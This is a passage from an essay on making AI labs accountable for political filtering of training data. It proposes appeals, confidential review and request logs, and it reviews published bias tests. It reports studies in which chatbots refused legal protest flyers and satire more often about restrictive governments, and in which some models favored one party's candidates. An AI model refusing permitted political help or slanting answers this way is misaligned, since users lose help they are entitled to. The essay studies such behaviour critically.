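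Site owners need a way to appeal to someone who had no part in the decision. The public relations firm appeals and loses, because it never told readers that it owned the sites. A retired printer who runs one of the other eleven sites appeals and wins, because he shows that he bought his site two years ago, that the register is out of date, and that he now credits the firm for the articles he buys from it. Platforms have set a precedent for such appeals, but their experience also shows that an appeal achieves little if the company withholds the evidence or ignores the result.

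An appeal for site owners would not help the residents who commented on other people's websites. A residents' association could instead send the lab the addresses of 500 public posts by its members and ask how many the filters kept. The lab would run the same test on 500 posts by supporters. If it kept 310 of the residents' posts and 400 of the supporters', it should explain the difference to the association. Perhaps many of the residents' posts were too short. Three campaign groups already bring cases in bulk to Appeals Centre Europe, but nobody seems to have tried a similar request for a training filter. Manipulators could use these requests to learn what gets through the filters, so the lab should report only totals, and only for posts that were in the archive before it announced the test.

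Some evidence can't be public, so outsiders need to review it in confidence. The reviewers should include people who disagree about politics, and they should choose their own sample of discarded pages, which the lab must keep. There are several precedents for confidential access. European law makes the largest platforms pay for an independent audit every year. Members of the Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies, human rights groups, academics and investors, let independent assessors examine how they handle government demands. Anthropic gives outside evaluators, including the research group METR, access to models for safety tests. None of these arrangements was designed for political filtering, and a reviewer could still depend on money from the company under review, as Meta's Oversight Board does.

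Consultation is easier to arrange, but it lets outsiders check much less. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* describes feedback sessions with civil society organisations across the political spectrum. The participants could comment on ChatGPT's answers, but they would have needed the discarded data to find out what happened to the residents' posts.

By the time the printer wins his appeal, the lab has already trained its model, so it can only restore his pages in the next training run. Publishing a date for that would at least hold the lab to it. Meanwhile, the lab can unblock his site in its chatbot's search tool and notify anyone who reuses its corpus. The delay in retraining is the weakest part of the procedure, because the wind farm may be built before a model learns from his site.

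The lab should also log every government request. Suppose a minister who supports the wind farm sent the researcher's report to the lab. Readers should know this, even though it doesn't make the company register wrong, and the lab should check the minister's side too. When it does, it finds that the wind company's agency secretly runs three sites posing as residents' groups, and it excludes them under the same rule.

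Meta, Google and X already publish some information about government requests. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, Meta's review body, asks AI companies to disclose how they respond to any government request that affects a model's output, from training onwards. It also wants them to look for effects on human rights at every stage, starting with the choice of training data, though it doesn't propose that outsiders inspect the discarded text. A log of these requests is easy to evade, because a minister can make one by phone, and an engineer who knows what the minister wants may act without being asked. Outside reviewers could compare the log with the dates on which the company added sites to its blocklist.

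### Tests of what the models write

A lab could follow all of this and still produce a slanted model, so it should also test the model's answers. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published tests of political bias.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that uses 1,350 paired requests on 150 topics. The requests in each pair raise the same issue from opposite sides, such as health policy from a Democrat's and a Republican's. A second model judges whether both answers are equally thorough and well supported, whether they acknowledge the opposing view, and whether either is a refusal. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 percent for even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro 97, Grok 4 96, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 66. Anthropic's September 2026 system card reports 98.3 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt, up from 94.9 for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from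 5.1 to 2.1 percent. The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run site, published *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). It reports that Anthropic announced 99 percent for three newer models in October, but it found no margin of error or number of pairs given with that score.

Claude graded these answers. As a check, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample, and it agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness 92 percent of the time. Human graders in a similar test agreed only 85 percent of the time. The models are evidently consistent, but models that learned from much the same web text may miss the same biases. Anthropic concedes that the test concentrates on American politics and covers only one answer at a time, and that other definitions of bias could give quite different results.

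OpenAI's test looks for faults in single answers. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions, covering 100 topics in five versions that range from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. GPT-5 graded each answer from 0 to 1 for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
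- covering one side more fully than the other
- refusing without a good reason

The GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than earlier models, the worst of which scored 0.138. Lower scores mean less bias. Angry liberal questions biased the answers more than angry conservative ones did. These results are more than a year old, and OpenAI left web search out of the test.

OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT's answers show signs of political bias. Most of those answers have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political answers is a better measure. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 5.75 percent of American conversations with Claude touch on politics, policy or social issues. If ChatGPT's share is similar and OpenAI's grader is right, less than about 0.17 percent of political answers, or one in 575, show signs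 of bias, which is still low.

Other researchers have found larger slants by asking different questions. Convovo, a research studio, ordered two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 American races, according to a TechCrunch report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92 percent of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97 percent. OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface and didn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

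Ordinary use does look different. In *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), the Algorithms+Elections Project had 160 Americans ask ChatGPT election questions from their own accounts. ChatGPT made an outright recommendation in only 2 of its 576 answers to requests for voting advice. But when it could draw on its memory of earlier conversations, its answers leaned slightly towards the user's own party, by a tenth of a standard deviation. Most audits would miss this because they use blank accounts.

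Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study in which researchers had six models write 148,000 texts on Swedish political issues. All except Grok took middling positions, and Grok differed most on migration, crime and gender. An earlier version of Grok had scored 96 percent on Anthropic's test. The two results are compatible because a model can argue both sides well when asked and still favor one side when the prompt doesn't specify which to take.

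### The Oversight Board's study of ten models

The Oversight Board tested whether models are more reluctant to criticise governments that punish criticism. In March 2026 its researchers put seven requests to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The requests concerned leaders and institutions in five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). The researchers made each request five times, in English, from an Australian internet address, and collected 13,524 answers.

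When asked for a protest flyer or a satirical limerick, the models refused 14 percent of requests about the permissive places and 34 percent about the restrictive ones. When asked for an opinion, they refused 41 percent for both groups. The models differed a great deal on flyers and limericks. Grok 4 Fast refused none, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16 percent for the permissive places and 59 percent for the restrictive ones. An Australian who wanted a flyer against the Saudi government would therefore have got less help than one who wanted a flyer against the British government, although both protests are legal in Australia.

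The Oversight Board says it can't determine what caused the difference, and it warns that the models' own explanations are unreliable. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, cited Thailand's law against insulting the king. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to write a flyer against Xi Jinping "or any other political leader", but wrote one against Donald Trump all five times. Censorship may have left the models with few Thai or Saudi protest flyers to learn from. Post-training may have taught them to protect users, since 57 percent of the answers advising against protest in the restrictive places mentioned risk, compared with 12 percent in the permissive ones. Or a company may have written a rule. Taiwan complicates any explanation based on local law, because it allows such criticism but had the fifth-highest refusal rate.

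The study was small, and most of the companies have since released newer models. Meta funds the Oversight Board and made one of the models studied, but had no role in the research.

### Tracing a slant to a filter

None of these tests can show whether a filter caused a result, or which one did. The answers also depend on the mix of topics in the training data, post-training, the system prompt, any web search, and sometimes the user's own history. Each can create a slant or hide one. In the Algorithms+Elections test, changing a single ChatGPT setting shifted the answers. In Convovo's test, Grok's search results included Turning Point Action's website in 23 percent of answers, which would influence its choice of candidate whatever xAI had removed from the training corpus. Post-training can also hide a slant by teaching a model to write two equally polished essays about the wind farm even if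 it has never read a resident's complaint.

To measure a filter's effect, a lab has to change only that filter. It could train two small models on corpora that differ only in whether the filter ran, give both the same post-training, and compare their answers. Waight and colleagues used a similar design to measure the effect of Chinese scripted news. The result might not carry over exactly to a large model, but it would be much better evidence than a score for the finished chatbot.

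The lab should also test for missing arguments, which paired essays can easily hide. Suppose the minutes of the planning inquiry record twelve objections to the wind farm and twelve arguments for it. The lab asks each small model, many times, what people in such disputes argue. If the filtered model produces seven of the objections and eleven of the arguments in favor, while the unfiltered one produces eleven of each, the filter has probably removed something residents wanted to say. The lab can then search the discarded pages for the four missing objections. It would still have to decide whether to restore them, but both sides can check the list of arguments in the minutes.

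### Objections

A public blocklist helps manipulators by showing them which sites a lab has found. The lab can reduce the harm by publishing the list only after it has finalized the training corpus, when manipulators can no longer get material from a new address into that model. It can also withhold an entry for a limited time while an investigation continues, if the outside reviewers see it. Classifiers need more protection than lists of sites. Anyone with a copy of a classifier could reword a planted article until it passed, so the lab should publish the classifier's purpose and error rates but show the program itself only to reviewers.

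A lab would need to hear appeals only about sites it has accused of deception, which might number in the hundreds or thousands rather than billions. For everything else, the lab relies on samples. A sample of 2,000 posts gives nearly the same margin of error whether it comes from a million posts or a billion. Small labs may still find the work too expensive. A small lab that reuses another lab's corpus could publish that lab's records and check only the filters it adds itself.

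Nobody has a right to a place in a corpus, and many writers would rather be left out. The case for the procedure rests on what the lab tells its users. If a lab openly built a chatbot for opponents of wind farms, it could choose text to suit them and owe the public little more than a clear label. But a lab that calls its chatbot objective invites people on both sides to rely on it, and they can't judge whether it is objective without knowing what the lab left out. The blogger benefits from the procedure mainly because those users have an interest in hearing her.

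The objection that neutrality is impossible is correct about effects, because no lab can find a corpus with the right balance of opinion. The procedure instead requires the lab to apply the same rule to the gas company's twelve newspapers and the wind company's three residents' groups, which is difficult but possible. The lab still has to make some political choices. If its quality classifier removes 3 percent of opponents' posts and 1 percent of supporters', but also makes the model better at mathematics, the lab has to decide whether the improvement justifies the gap. Opponents of the wind farm may reject that decision, but if they can see both percentages, they can argue about it or choose a chatbot from a lab that decided differently.
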